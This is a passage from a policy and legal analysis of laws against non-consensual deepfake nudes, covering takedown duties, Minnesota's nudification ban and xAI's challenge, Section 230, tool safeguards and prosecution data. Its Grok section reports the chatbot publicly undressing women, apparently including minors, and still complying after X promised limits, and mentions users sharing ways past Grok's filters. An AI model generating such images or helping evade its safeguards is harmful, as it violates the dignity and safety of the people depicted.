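The sample is small and covers one platform, but a result of 25 to none is unlikely to be due to chance. The reason is less certain. A platform that ignores a valid copyright notice can lose its protection from the copyright owner's claim for damages, whereas in 2024 nobody could penalise X for ignoring a nudity report. X also allows consensual adult nudity, so its moderators may have been unable to tell that these pictures were non-consensual, which they did not need to know to act on a copyright notice. Both explanations support a removal duty triggered by the victim's statement, although the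 FTC's penalties will be as effective as copyright liability only if platforms expect the agency to impose them.

Li Qiwei, the lead author, told Hindi (2026) in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* that legal pressure works, unlike platform goodwill. She also pointed out that victims still have to search for the pictures, document them, report them and start again when they reappear on another site.

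Nobody seems to have published a comparable test since the duties began. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* compared platforms' reporting routes around the American deadline and found, for example, that Bluesky users had to log in to report. It did not measure how fast platforms respond. Average removal times published under Ofcom's rules could help, if ministers make the promised regulations, though an average can hide a few pictures that stayed up for months.

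Even with full compliance, removal may come late. Qiwei and colleagues note that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours of posting. If Chloe reports Ben's post after a day and the forum removes it 48 hours later, most of the people who were going to see it will already have seen it.

### False claims and over-removal

Much of the case for Miers's charge of censorship rests on two protections that the DMCA has and the US Take It Down Act lacks. Under the DMCA, a user whose post is removed can send a counter-notice, and the platform must then generally restore the post within 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. A person who knowingly misrepresents a claim can also owe damages. If a rival impersonates an adult performer to get her own picture removed, the Take It Down Act gives her no right to an explanation or to have the picture restored.

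Financial incentives make this worse. Suppose a platform thinks there is one chance in a hundred that a doubtful request is genuine, and one in ten that the FTC would penalise a wrong refusal. With a penalty of $53,088, the expected cost of refusing is $53,088 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about $53. One user's post earns the platform far less than that, and investigating also costs money, so the cheapest choice is to remove the picture without looking at it.

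Parts of this objection have decent answers. Refusing a request that is almost certainly false looks like reasonable compliance, and the FTC asks platforms to tell people if they did not remove a picture and why, so it evidently expects some refusals. A counter-notice on the copyright model would also help abusers, because an abuser could send one and the person depicted would have to go to court to keep the picture down. Most platforms could reduce the harm from wrongful removals by hearing an appeal while the picture stays down, which Congress neither requires nor forbids. Under the Online Safety Act, British users can already complain if a service takes down their content as illegal.

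Requiring proof of identity would stop many false claims, but it would force victims to send a passport to the pornographic site hosting their picture. The *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), written in March, explains that British ministers may add requirements for evidence or declarations if experience shows misuse. Parliament added the declaration of good faith in April. Someone who makes a false report faces few consequences under either law. A penalty for knowingly lying would be a sensible addition to both, since it would not burden an honest victim.

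End-to-end encryption poses a different difficulty for platforms, because only the sender and the recipients can read a message. Congress listed messages among the content that brings a service under the Act, and it exempted email but not encrypted messaging. If Ben had sent the fake to a private group on an encrypted app, the provider could not have searched for it. A provider might respond by scanning pictures on people's phones before encryption, which would weaken the privacy of everyone who uses the app, including abuse victims hiding from a partner.

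The Act can be read less severely, since a provider that cannot read messages does not know of any copies, and it is hard to call breaking its own encryption a reasonable effort. If a group member reports a message, that person's phone can send the provider a readable copy, and the provider can act on the sender's account. But Congress could easily have written an exemption and did not, so providers carry the risk until a court or the FTC settles the point. British law is clearer about scanning, because Ofcom's codes may not recommend automated analysis of privately communicated content.

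Over-removal is therefore a real risk in the American design, but nobody has yet measured how often it happens. The narrow subject limits the damage, because most requests should concern a nude or sexual picture, and losing one by mistake usually matters less than losing a news report. Still, performers may lose income and artists may lose an audience. Li made a similar point to Hindi, saying that the harder question is what else gets removed along with the abusive images.

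### Judging nudity and judging meaning

The duty is harder to carry out if legislators extend it to edits that are not sexual, because the reviewer has to work out what the picture means rather than look for an exposed breast. A picture edited to darken a mayor's skin may be a racist smear, a satirical comment on something she said or a poster for a play. To tell which, the reviewer would need the caption, the account's history and some knowledge of local politics, all within 48 hours.

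The following table uses invented figures to show the effect on errors. Each row starts with 10,000 removal requests. In the first row, reviewers correctly remove 98% of the images that break the rule and wrongly remove 5% of those that do not. In the other two, reviewers face the harder question and decide correctly 80% of the time.

| Rule | Requests that are justified | Rightly removed | Wrongly left up | Wrongly removed | Share of removals that are wrong |
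|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 9,000 | 8,820 | 180 | 50 | 0.6% |
| Meaning, same mix of requests | 9,000 | 7,200 | 1,800 | 200 | 2.7% |
| Meaning, fewer justified requests | 4,000 | 3,200 | 800 | 1,200 | 27% |

Harder judgements alone raise the number of mistakes from 230 to 2,000, and most of the added mistakes leave victims without help. The share of removals that are wrong rises sharply only when fewer requests are justified. That seems likely for edits, because harmless ones are common and people who dislike a joke about themselves have a reason to report it. A platform that granted every request to avoid judging them would make 1,000 mistakes under the nudity rule and 6,000 in the case in the last row.

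Hash matching would then spread each mistake to other copies of the image. The software matches the picture without considering its context. This does little harm with a nude, since a newspaper can report on the abuse without printing the image. But a newspaper exposing a racist edit of the mayor might well print the edit, and its copy would have the same hash as the original smear. If legislators want copies of such edits to come down, a match could send the new post to a reviewer instead of blocking it, though reviewers would then have to make more of the kind of judgements they get wrong.

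## Rules for the tools that make the images

A removal request can succeed only after someone has made and posted the picture and the victim has found it, so legislators have begun to regulate the software too. They moved faster after the winter of 2025–26, when Grok publicly edited photos on X to undress women at users' request. Minnesota, the United Kingdom and the European Union have since banned such tools in different ways. They disagree most about who is responsible when people misuse an editor that also has many harmless uses.

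### The Grok episode

In late December 2025, X added a feature that let users edit a picture with Grok and post the result in one click. A user could also reply to a woman's photograph with an instruction such as "put a bikini on her", and the Grok account would post the altered picture in the same thread. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, a study of the technology behind synthetic intimate images, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) stress that Grok both made and distributed the pictures. Older nudification apps gave the customer a file, which he might or might not share.

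Bloomberg reported that the Grok account was posting more than 6,700 sexualised images an hour, based on one researcher's analysis of a day of its posts. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected about 20,000 images that Grok had made between 25 December and 1 January. Just over half showed people in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis, and about 2% seemed to show someone aged 18 or younger.

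The highest estimate came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million pictures that Grok posted in the 11 days after the feature's launch. It classed 65% of the sample as photorealistic sexualised images, which implies about 3 million in total, or 190 a minute. An estimated 23,000 appeared to show children. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites these figures in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

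Chance hardly affects the 65%, because the sample is large. The figure for children rests on about 100 pictures, so chance alone could move it by a fifth in either direction. A bigger problem is that the group looked at the finished pictures but not the instructions behind them. Its total of 3 million therefore includes people who edited photographs of themselves, invented characters, and women who were already wearing swimsuits in the original, so it is not a count of victims. Even if only one in ten pictures was an unwanted edit of a real person, Grok would still have made 300,000 such edits in 11 days.

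Some users wanted changes that had little to do with nudity. The magazine WIRED reviewed 500 Grok images from early January and found that in about 5% of them users had added or removed a woman's religious or cultural clothing, such as a hijab or sari. That is about 25 images, too few to support an estimate for the whole platform. A Labour MP has sued xAI over images in which she appeared to be chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault.

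Existing definitions missed many of these requests. The bikini edits fell outside the federal list of body parts and probably outside the English definition. The hijab edits fell outside both. If the MP stayed dressed in the chloroform pictures, American law would probably not treat them as intimate, while an English court might ask whether a reasonable person would consider the scene sexual. Some of the law was also not yet in force, since the English creation offence did not begin until February and the American removal duty not until May.

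Federal prosecutors would also have had to decide who published the picture, because the user typed a request and the Grok account posted the result. A prosecutor could argue that the user knew the reply would be public, which seems right, but Congress was evidently thinking of people who upload files.

X first responded on 9 January by limiting the Grok account's image generation to paying subscribers. Ding and colleagues explain that journalists soon found free users could reach the same model through the Grok website, the Grok app and other parts of X. On 14 January X announced that the account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers, and that Grok would block such pictures in places where they were illegal. When The Verge reported on a lawsuit against xAI by the commentator Ashley St. Clair, it found that the bot was still complying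 with such requests.

### How the bans differ

Minnesota's HF 1606 holds a company responsible for the images its service produces. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service must not let a user "nudify" a picture with it, which means altering or generating a picture so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part is hers. The person counts as identifiable if she recognises herself, which avoids the uncertainty in other statutes about whose recognition matters.

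Minnesota took its list of intimate parts from its sexual assault law. The list includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, and the state's lawyers accept that the ban covers an edit that puts a fully clothed person in a Speedo. The ban would therefore cover many of the bikini requests that other definitions missed.

The state does not have to prove that the company knew about the picture or was careless, and it does not matter whether the person shown agreed. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person shown can also sue for up to three times her losses, plus punitive damages. The only exemption is for services that require "technical skill", meaning substantial individual skill and judgement in shaping the output, which would cover painting a nude body onto a photograph by hand but not typing a short prompt.

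The British offence depends instead on what the tool is for. Clyde & Co's legal summary, *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, describes it as creating or distributing AI tools designed to generate fake intimate images. An app advertised with the slogan "Undress Any Girl You Want", which Minnesota legislators heard about, plainly qualifies. An open model further trained on nudes for this purpose probably does too. Grok probably does not, because xAI built it as a general assistant. Proof of a tool's purpose will usually also be strong evidence of what its maker knew. The same Act makes a company criminally liable if a senior manager commits an offence within the scope of their authority, so prosecutors could charge the business as well as the manager who approved the tool.

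Two other American states had already tried versions of these approaches. Tennessee punishes people who knowingly produce or distribute tools designed to make the prohibited material. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue a developer of image software if someone used the software to make a deepfake and the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. Ding and colleagues point out that a nudification app nobody has used could break the law in Tennessee but not in Arkansas.

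Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's general law on AI systems, the AI Act, has prohibited nudification apps and AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The prohibitions apply to companies that sell AI systems and organisations that use them, but not to individuals acting for purely personal reasons. A regulator can find a breach without proving knowledge, but it considers intent and negligence when setting the fine, which can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament entered the negotiations wanting to exempt general systems with effective safety measures, which would make the test similar to the one in Arkansas.

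| Law | What makes a company liable | State of mind | General editor whose filter fails once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | A user succeeds in nudifying a picture | None required | Liable, up to $500,000 |
| United Kingdom | It makes or supplies a tool designed for fake intimate images | Usually evident from the design | Probably not liable |
| Arkansas | Someone used its tool, and it lacked reasonable safeguards | None beyond the poor safeguards | Liable only if the safeguards were unreasonable |
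| European Union | It markets or uses a prohibited system | None for a breach, but relevant to the fine | Probably depends on its safety measures |

Suppose, using invented figures, that people try a million times a year to undress real people with a general-purpose image editor, and its filters stop 99.5% of the attempts. The company would still produce 5,000 fake nudes a year. If all the attempts came from Minnesota, its theoretical liability there would be $2.5 billion. In Britain it would probably have committed no offence. An Arkansas judge would have to decide whether 99.5% was good enough, and would want to know what competitors achieve and how much a better filter costs.

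The safeguards test seems the best of the three for general image editors. A design test doesn't cover the product that caused the public outcry, and strict liability punishes companies whether or not they were careful. But judging whether safeguards are reasonable requires good evidence about what filters can do, and companies hold most of that evidence.

### xAI's challenge in Minnesota

Legislators passed HF 1606 by 197 votes to 1 across the two houses, and the governor signed it on 7 May 2026. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It argued that the law was overbroad, but did not dispute that Minnesota may stop people from spreading fake nudes without consent. The state answers xAI's main objections in its brief.

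xAI objected that the law covers pictures with no nudity in them, and gave the examples of politicians in a reflecting pool and in a boxing ring. The state replied that the wrong lies in showing someone's intimate parts when she did not choose to show them. A competitive swimmer has chosen to appear in a Speedo, and a man photographed in a suit has not. That is a coherent account of the harm, and it would fit any edit that changes what a person chose to present. It is also much broader than the interest in sexual privacy that American courts have accepted.

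xAI also complained that the law has no exception for political, artistic or medical work, and asked about a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. The state gave two replies. A satirist could make the picture with Photoshop, and the law exempts parody anyway because it covers only realistic images. The second reply is doubtful. Legislators asked whether a reasonable person would believe that the body part belongs to the politician, not whether the scene took place. A convincing bare chest could pass that test even if its owner is wrestling a bear. The first reply has a weakness too, since Photoshop now includes AI tools of its own, and a skilled forger working by hand may produce a more convincing fake than a chatbot does.

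The state's answer on consent is its weakest. It argued that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, but that does not help a performer who sells synthetic nudes to avoid undressing. The Minnesota Supreme Court had upheld the state's sharing offence in *Casillas* partly because it applied only where consent was missing, and HF 1606 has no such limit.

To support strict liability, the state cited xAI's own report that in 2026 alone it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child abuse reports. The state argued that xAI clearly knew how to find illegal uses and had not stopped them. This shows that the problem was large, but it does not justify making a company pay when it has taken every reasonable precaution.

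Minnesota's boldest argument was that the First Amendment does not apply. The state said that Grok Imagine, xAI's image tool, is a product people use to make images, and compared it to a lock pick used to break into a bookshop. It also argued that xAI could not speak for its users because the company's own rules forbid them to nudify people. According to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, those rules prohibit nude or sexualised images of real people made without their consent. But the statute also covers consensual pictures and some swimwear, and for those pictures the company's interests match its users'.

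The state was more convincing when it explained why it had targeted the tools. Other laws depend on someone seeing the image and identifying the person responsible, and evidence before the legislature suggested that more than half of victims do not know who made the images of them. The brief compares policing distribution to putting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak.

Judge Donovan Frank did not decide between these arguments. On 31 July the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) refused emergency relief because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. On 4 September Frank refused a preliminary injunction, an order that would have blocked the law during the case. He reasoned that xAI would have acted sooner if it had feared irreparable harm, and he found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State",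 according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The state had effectively compared xAI with challengers to a ban on prediction markets, which was due to take effect on the same day as the nudification ban. Those challengers had sued early enough to get a ruling in July.

MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported that Judge Frank called the constitutional issues "complex". AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. His ruling is therefore weak evidence that Minnesota's law is valid.

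The US Justice Department had filed a statement arguing that HF 1606 goes further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. It took no position on the injunction.

xAI appealed on the day it lost. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put the law on hold during the appeal, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). It is tempting to read the order as a sign that the judges doubt the law. Earlier in 2026, however, the same court had reversed an injunction in another free-speech case. The lower court there had presumed irreparable harm because the case raised a First Amendment issue, and the appeals judges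 held that the challengers' evidence did not show such harm. The judges must have thought that xAI had shown something more, but nobody outside the court knows whether it concerned the merits or the size of the fines.

The appeal was still pending in November. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, expects it to clarify what a state must prove about an AI company's state of mind to hold it liable. If the judges require knowledge or recklessness, Minnesota could probably repair the law by adding a requirement about safeguards. If they hold that making a picture of someone with their consent, or of someone in a swimsuit, is protected speech, the state would have to rewrite the definition.

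The law still had an effect. xAI told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users for fear of fines, and *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the tool had changed in the state before the September ruling. Minnesota took this as evidence that the company could comply cheaply, while xAI took it as evidence that the law was already keeping users from making lawful pictures. Both can be true, because switching off a feature stops both abusive and harmless edits.

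### Chatbots in Britain

The British design test leaves general chatbots largely to other rules, which had a gap. The Online Safety Act 2023 mainly regulates search engines and services on which users share content with each other. The platform's duties therefore apply when the Grok account posts a picture on X, where other users can see it. If a man instead asks a standalone chatbot for the same picture and it appears only on his screen, he may have committed the creation offence, but the company's legal duties were less clear.

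Clyde & Co describe doubts of this kind even though Ofcom had indicated that the Act probably already covers AI-generated content. Parliament responded in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 with a new offence of developing or supplying a chatbot that generates certain prohibited content. It also gave ministers the power to make regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content. This power is broad, but it has no effect until ministers use it, and it concerns illegal content. Editing a woman's headscarf out of a photo taken in a public street breaks no English intimate-image law, so regulations against illegal content would not by themselves require a chatbot to refuse to do it.

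### Section 230 and a company's own output

American companies have a defence that British ones lack. Section 230, part of a 1996 federal statute, provides that nobody may treat an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". This immunity long let platforms ignore victims' complaints. It covers only other people's content. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating content counts as its provider and has no immunity for it.

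If a Grok user makes a fake nude of a colleague and uploads it to Reddit, Reddit keeps its Section 230 immunity from her claim for damages because it did not create the picture. xAI's position is harder to defend because its model generated the naked body, the part that harms her, from the user's photograph and a few words. Courts have generally denied immunity to services that contribute materially to what makes content unlawful, and generating the body seems to be a clear example. In a 2023 Supreme Court hearing about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that a program that generates its own content goes beyond what the statute protects, though his remark is not binding.

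A company can argue that it only offers a neutral tool, and that the user had the idea, chose the victim and typed the instruction. This argument has some force for a word processor or a hand-operated photo editor, but it weakens as the software does more of the work.

Lawyers have also tried to avoid the question. According to The Verge, St. Clair's complaint argues that Grok is a public nuisance and "unreasonably dangerous as designed". A product defect claim concerns what the company built, not what it published, so the immunity may not apply. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida accepted that a chatbot app could be a product for the purpose of such a claim.

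Minnesota's legislators left Section 230 untouched and told courts to interpret HF 1606 consistently with it. In the xAI case, the state argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company because Grok Imagine merely helps users create their own content. It quotes a ruling that tools for communicating other people's content are not content themselves, but the court in that case held a website immune under Section 230. If the images are the users' content, xAI has a stronger claim to immunity. xAI's own argument weakens that claim, because the more it presents the images as its own expression, the more clearly it is their provider. Its lawsuit relies only on the First Amendment, so the Eighth Circuit may not need to decide who creates a generated picture.

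### What a safeguard can check

Whichever test a legislature adopts, a company has to comply by building safeguards, which a developer can add at several stages. Suppose that Adam, the student who made a fake nude of his classmate Chloe, uploads her holiday photo to a general image editor instead of a nudification app.

The developer may have removed nude pictures from the training data so that the model draws naked bodies badly. This helps, but Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could still produce child abuse images after such filtering. The editor can also scan Adam's instruction for words such as "undress", but he can avoid those words, and people share ways to do so. In January, 404 Media, a technology news site, reported on a Telegram channel where users kept finding new ways past Grok's restrictions.

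Software can then examine the snapshot to detect a face and estimate whether the person is a child. It can also compare the face or a typed name with a list of famous people, but this doesn't protect private people like Chloe. It will have more trouble telling a photograph of a real woman from a realistic picture of an invented one. Finally, a classifier can check the finished picture for nudity before Adam sees it. This is probably the most useful check, because it doesn't depend on what he typed.

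None of these checks can establish consent, because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to the change. An image editor can ask a user to tick a box confirming consent, but the user can tick it without having consent. Fewer than half of the nudification apps in one study asked about consent.

An image editor can verify consent only if it collects evidence from the person shown. It could compare a live selfie with the face in the photograph, which would let people edit pictures of themselves. OpenAI's video app Sora, launched in 2025, let users record their own face and voice and choose who could put them in videos. Such systems work for people who enrol, but for everyone else the developer must either refuse the edit or trust the user.

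General-purpose image editors can refuse to generate nudity with little loss to users, since few people have a good reason to undress a stranger with one. Refusing ordinary edits would make the editors nearly useless. A tool that refused to alter any face without an enrolment record could not remove red-eye from a wedding photograph or repair a picture of someone's late grandfather.

Unlike a platform's moderators, an image-editing tool has the original photograph, the instruction and the result, so it can detect what has changed. A moderator who receives a portrait of a dark-skinned man cannot tell that he was white in the original. HF 1606 depends on this comparison, because a picture counts only if it shows something that the original did not. Legislators could use the same structure to cover changes of race or dress. The tool could at least detect the change, record it or add a label,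 but it could not distinguish a racist joke from a casting test for a play.

### Models, shops, payments and hosting

A law aimed at image editors covers only part of the technology behind synthetic intimate images, which Ding and colleagues sort into 11 categories, from training datasets to payment processors. They found that only five of 63 laws from 44 states explicitly targeted technology companies. The rest mostly punished people who make, request or share the pictures. HF 1606, which came later, covers apps and websites but, by their reading, not the underlying models. Among these technologies, the federal Take It Down Act covers only the platforms that distribute the pictures.

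Their study gathers evidence about most of the other points where someone could intervene:

| Point of control | What investigators found | What has happened there |
|---|---|---|
| Models and the sites that share them | Nearly 35,000 modified versions of open models for deepfakes, most of them sexual | Civitai, a model-sharing site, banned models of real people in 2025, and users copied over 5,000 to another site |
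| Search engines | Almost every search for a public figure's name plus "deepfake" led to a deepfake pornography site on the first page | 47 state attorneys general asked search companies to block such results |
| Advertising | 34 nudification services drew 24 million visitors in one month of 2023, relying on social media advertising | Minnesota banned the advertising in HF 1606 |
| App stores | 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's store that could undress people | Both companies removed dozens after press coverage |
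| Payments | Undressing sites formed a market worth an estimated $36 million | The same 47 attorneys general asked card and payment companies to cut off sellers |
| Hosting and sign-in | Amazon and Cloudflare served 62 of 85 nudification sites, and Google handled sign-in for 53 | A service provider's withdrawal shut down MrDeepFakes, the best-known deepfake pornography site, in 2025 |

Investigators counted more than 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue for the apps in the two stores, far more than the $36 million estimated for undressing sites. Although the apps could undress people, many users presumably wanted them for harmless face swaps. The app figures therefore measure how widely the capability has spread, not how often people abused it.

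The hosting figures are the most striking because so few companies are involved. A prosecutor would struggle to find the owners of 85 websites in several countries, but could easily find Amazon and Cloudflare. App stores have similar power over large companies. NBC News reported in April 2026 that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its store over sexualised deepfakes, nearly four months before Minnesota's law took effect.

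Control through payment and hosting companies is fast, but it lacks the protections courts are supposed to provide. A payment company that wants to avoid trouble may drop every seller of nude pictures, including performers who sell only images of themselves, and it owes them no hearing. The risk to lawful businesses would grow if attorneys general asked the same companies to cut off tools for changing race or age, since nearly every photo app can do that. A hosting company can recognize an undressing site by its name, but it would have to judge a general photo editor by how customers use it, which it cannot see.

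Ding and colleagues also found no study linking nudification sites to particular models. The sites state that they use generative AI but not which model. Until someone traces the connection, legislators cannot know whether rules for a handful of model developers would affect most of the sites or hardly any. Open models limit every measure in the table, because someone who has downloaded one can run it on his own computer without an app store, a card payment or a hosting company, and only the offences aimed at him personally still apply.

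## Prosecutions, penalties and the effect on supply

Those personal offences matter only if police and prosecutors use them. Parliament has created or widened intimate image offences for England and Wales five times since 2015, yet police charge someone in only about one in twenty recorded cases. Regulators have also moved slowly. A study of three forums around the time the Take It Down Act passed found no fall in the sharing of sexual deepfakes.

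### From report to charge in England and Wales

Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, used freedom of information law to ask all 43 police forces in England and Wales for their figures on intimate image abuse. Jones, in *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates*, analyses data from the 25 forces that broke down their outcomes. Between July 2021 and February 2026, these forces recorded 21,905 offences and charged or summonsed a suspect in 1,047 of them, or 4.8%. London's Metropolitan Police, the largest force, did not supply data in time.

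The period includes 31 January 2024, when prosecutors stopped having to prove a motive for sharing. If motive had been the main obstacle, charges should have risen afterwards:

| Year to June | Offences recorded | Charges or summonses | Charge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, under the old offence | 4,058 | 236 | 5.8% |
| 2025, under the new one | 5,151 | 233 | 4.5% |

Almost all of the growth in recorded offences came in the last of those years, the year to June 2025, when they rose by 25.8%. The previous year's total must therefore have been about 4,100, barely above the 2022 figure. In the eight months after June 2025, the same forces recorded another 4,065 offences, a rate of about 6,100 a year. The reform seems to have led police to record more cases without leading to more charges, although Solicitors Journal had thought the reform's wider wording might increase prosecutions.

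The comparison is slightly unfair to the new law because police had longer to finish the older cases, and some recent ones may still end in a charge. Forces also had no formal duty to record threats to share an image as a separate offence before January 2024, so part of the growth reflects better record-keeping. But the charge rate was low under the old law too. Oppenheim (2023), in *Criminal charges for revenge porn still ‘woefully low’ as cases soar*, reported that only about 4% of 13,860 recorded offences had led to court action.

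Figures from individual forces for the new offence's first year are similarly low. Northamptonshire Police received 99 reports from adult victims, made 25 arrests and issued one summons. Dorset Police received 70 reports and charged five people. Nationally, police recorded around 13,000 offences in the year to March 2025 under two new headings, image sharing and "cyberflashing" (sending someone an unwanted picture of genitals), according to End Violence Against Women's *Latest data shows image based abuse and cyberflashing are behind increase* (2025). The published counts do not separate fakes from real photographs, so they do not show how often police charge people who make deepfakes.

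Conviction figures are incomplete. When asked how many cases under the new offences had ended in a conviction, the Office for National Statistics referred the requester to the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases. The CPS keeps no central count of how many of these defendants courts convict and imprison. For the CPS's *'Revenge porn' prosecutions and outcomes for West Yorkshire police 2021 to 2024*, staff had to read the files one by one. They found 47 convictions in three and a half years, with 36 of those offenders receiving custodial sentences.

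The CPS had destroyed another 27 files. Even if all 27 cases had ended in conviction without custody, about half of the convicted offenders would still have received custodial sentences. Courts in West Yorkshire, at least, do not treat the offence as trivial, but most cases never reach sentencing.

### Where the cases are lost

Jones's totals show that police often know who the suspect is. The shares below come from her figures, and the last row is what remains after subtracting the others:

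| Outcome, July 2021 to February 2026 | Offences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Charge or summons | 1,047 | 4.8% |
| Suspect known, victim withdrew or could not support the case | 6,848 | 31.3% |
| Suspect known, victim willing, but evidence too weak | 5,417 | 24.7% |
| Everything else, such as no suspect found, a caution or an open case | 8,593 | 39.2% |

More cases were lost to victim withdrawal than to any other cause the forces identified. Refuge's support workers hear from women whom officers blamed for sharing the pictures in the first place. Police told some victims of threats to come back once the image was online, although threatening to share it had been a crime since 2021. Others feared that many officers would look at the pictures, or that the man would retaliate. Refuge (2026) says its specialist team has never supported a survivor whose abuser was convicted of threatening to share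 an image.

Police leaders accept much of this criticism. In the Women and Equalities Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), Sam Millar, an assistant chief constable who ran the national police programme on violence against women, told MPs that a campaigner was in touch with 450 deepfake victims, only two of whom had had a good experience with the police. The campaigner herself had gone to seven police stations. An MP described a victim who gave a three-hour account to one officer and had to repeat it to another a few days later. Police lost the recording of another woman's four-hour interview.

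These accounts come from people who sought help from campaigners or a charity, so they probably overstate how often officers behave badly. The outcome codes do not record why victims withdrew, and some may have done so because the picture was taken down and they wanted to forget it. But that does not adequately explain why almost a third of cases end with the victim withdrawing.

Weak evidence is the other large cause. Victims often have no copy of the picture, which is on the suspect's phone. Refuge's workers describe officers inviting the suspect to a voluntary interview, which gave him time to delete files, and taking the victim's phone instead of his. Among cases with a known suspect and a victim willing to proceed, excluding minor outcomes such as cautions, police charged about one in six.

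The differences between forces suggest that practice matters at least as much as the statute. Under the same law, Cheshire charged suspects in 10.4% of its recorded cases, Devon and Cornwall did so in 3.0%, and Dyfed-Powys charged one suspect in 112 cases. If every force had matched Cheshire, the 25 forces would have charged about 2,270 people instead of 1,047. Some of the gap may come from how forces record cases, since a force that records every complaint will have a lower charge rate than one that records only the strong ones.

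Other cases have ended because of delay. Until recently, prosecutors had only six months from the offence to bring a base charge of sharing. In a letter published by the Women and Equalities Committee as *Government’s response to WEC’s NCII report* (2025), the committee's chair, Sarah Owen, gave the example of a woman who discovers after nine months that a man has made and shared a fake of her. Prosecutors could charge him with making it but not with sharing it, which she called "baffling". The government had replied that the more serious sharing offence had no such limit. That offence requires intent to cause distress, so prosecutors still had to prove motive when a victim found out late.

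Parliament then relented, and the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends to sharing cases the longer time limit that already applied to making fakes. Police also opened a national online reporting service in February 2026, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council announcement *New online reporting service for victims of intimate image abuse* (2026). The service should spare victims from having to report in person at a police station, but it doesn't help officers get into suspects' phones.

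### Images left on offenders' devices

Offenders do not always lose the images when they are convicted. English courts can make a deprivation order, which removes property used in a crime, but they rarely did so for these offences. They made 24 orders from 2017 to 2023 and 17 in the first nine months of 2024, according to a written answer by Lord Ponsonby, then a justice minister, republished by Parallel Parliament.

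Deprivation orders were rare before the increase. SWGfL's *Why Perpetrators of Intimate Image Abuse Are Allowed to Keep Their Victims' Images* cites an Observer analysis that found deprivation orders in three of 98 cases over six months. Refuge's workers have seen police return a man's device without wiping it and only advise him not to share the pictures again. Millar told MPs that police returned devices to offenders on their release from prison.

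Prosecutors changed their guidance in March 2025 so that offenders could expect to lose the devices holding the images, according to Inner Temple Library's *Non-consensual intimate images set to be seized from abusers* (2025). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 went further by creating an image deletion order, and a court that declines to make one must give its reasons. The order can require offenders to delete their own copies and take down images they have posted, and Kingsley Napley notes that breaching it is a crime. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Schedule 13* (2026) contains new offences of taking or copying intimate images, but the government's legislation website still marked it as not in force in July.

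A court order to delete images achieves less when the images are synthetic. Nobody can recover a real photograph once every copy is deleted, but an offender who deletes a fake can make another from the same source photo in a minute.

### Prosecutions and penalties in other countries

The criminal offences in the US Take It Down Act have applied since May 2025. The first conviction came in 2026, when a man in Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children. The last two were already crimes before the Act, so prosecutors could have charged him without it. A better test of the new offence would be a case like Ben's in the earlier example, where a man posts one fake of one adult and commits no other crime.

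Ireland has a longer record, as "Coco's Law" has made it a crime to share or threaten to share intimate images without consent since February 2021. Prosecutors brought 43 cases in 2023, 53 in 2024 and 75 in 2025, according to Kildare Nationalist's *Number of 'Coco's Law' prosecutions last year rises by over 40%* (2026). Irish prosecutions kept growing while charges in the 25 English and Welsh forces stayed flat. The cause could be better policing, more reports or officers still learning to use a new law.

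South Korea has arrested far more people specifically for sexual deepfakes. In September 2024, after students discovered Telegram groups that traded fake nudes of classmates and teachers, the National Assembly made it a crime to possess or knowingly view such images. It also removed the need to prove that the maker intended to distribute them. The National Police Agency reported 682 suspects in sexual deepfake cases in 2024, up from 120 in 2023. Teenagers made up 548 of the 682, including 104 children under 14, who are too young for criminal punishment. In the twelve months from November 2024, the police reported 1,448 suspects, 895 of them (62%) teenagers.

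These numbers mainly measure police effort, since officers ran a nationwide crackdown at the same time, and they cannot show whether students made fewer fakes. They do show whom police catch when they strictly enforce a broad offence. A 14-year-old who runs a classmate's photograph through an app has probably not weighed the risk of prison, and his school may be able to intervene sooner than a court.

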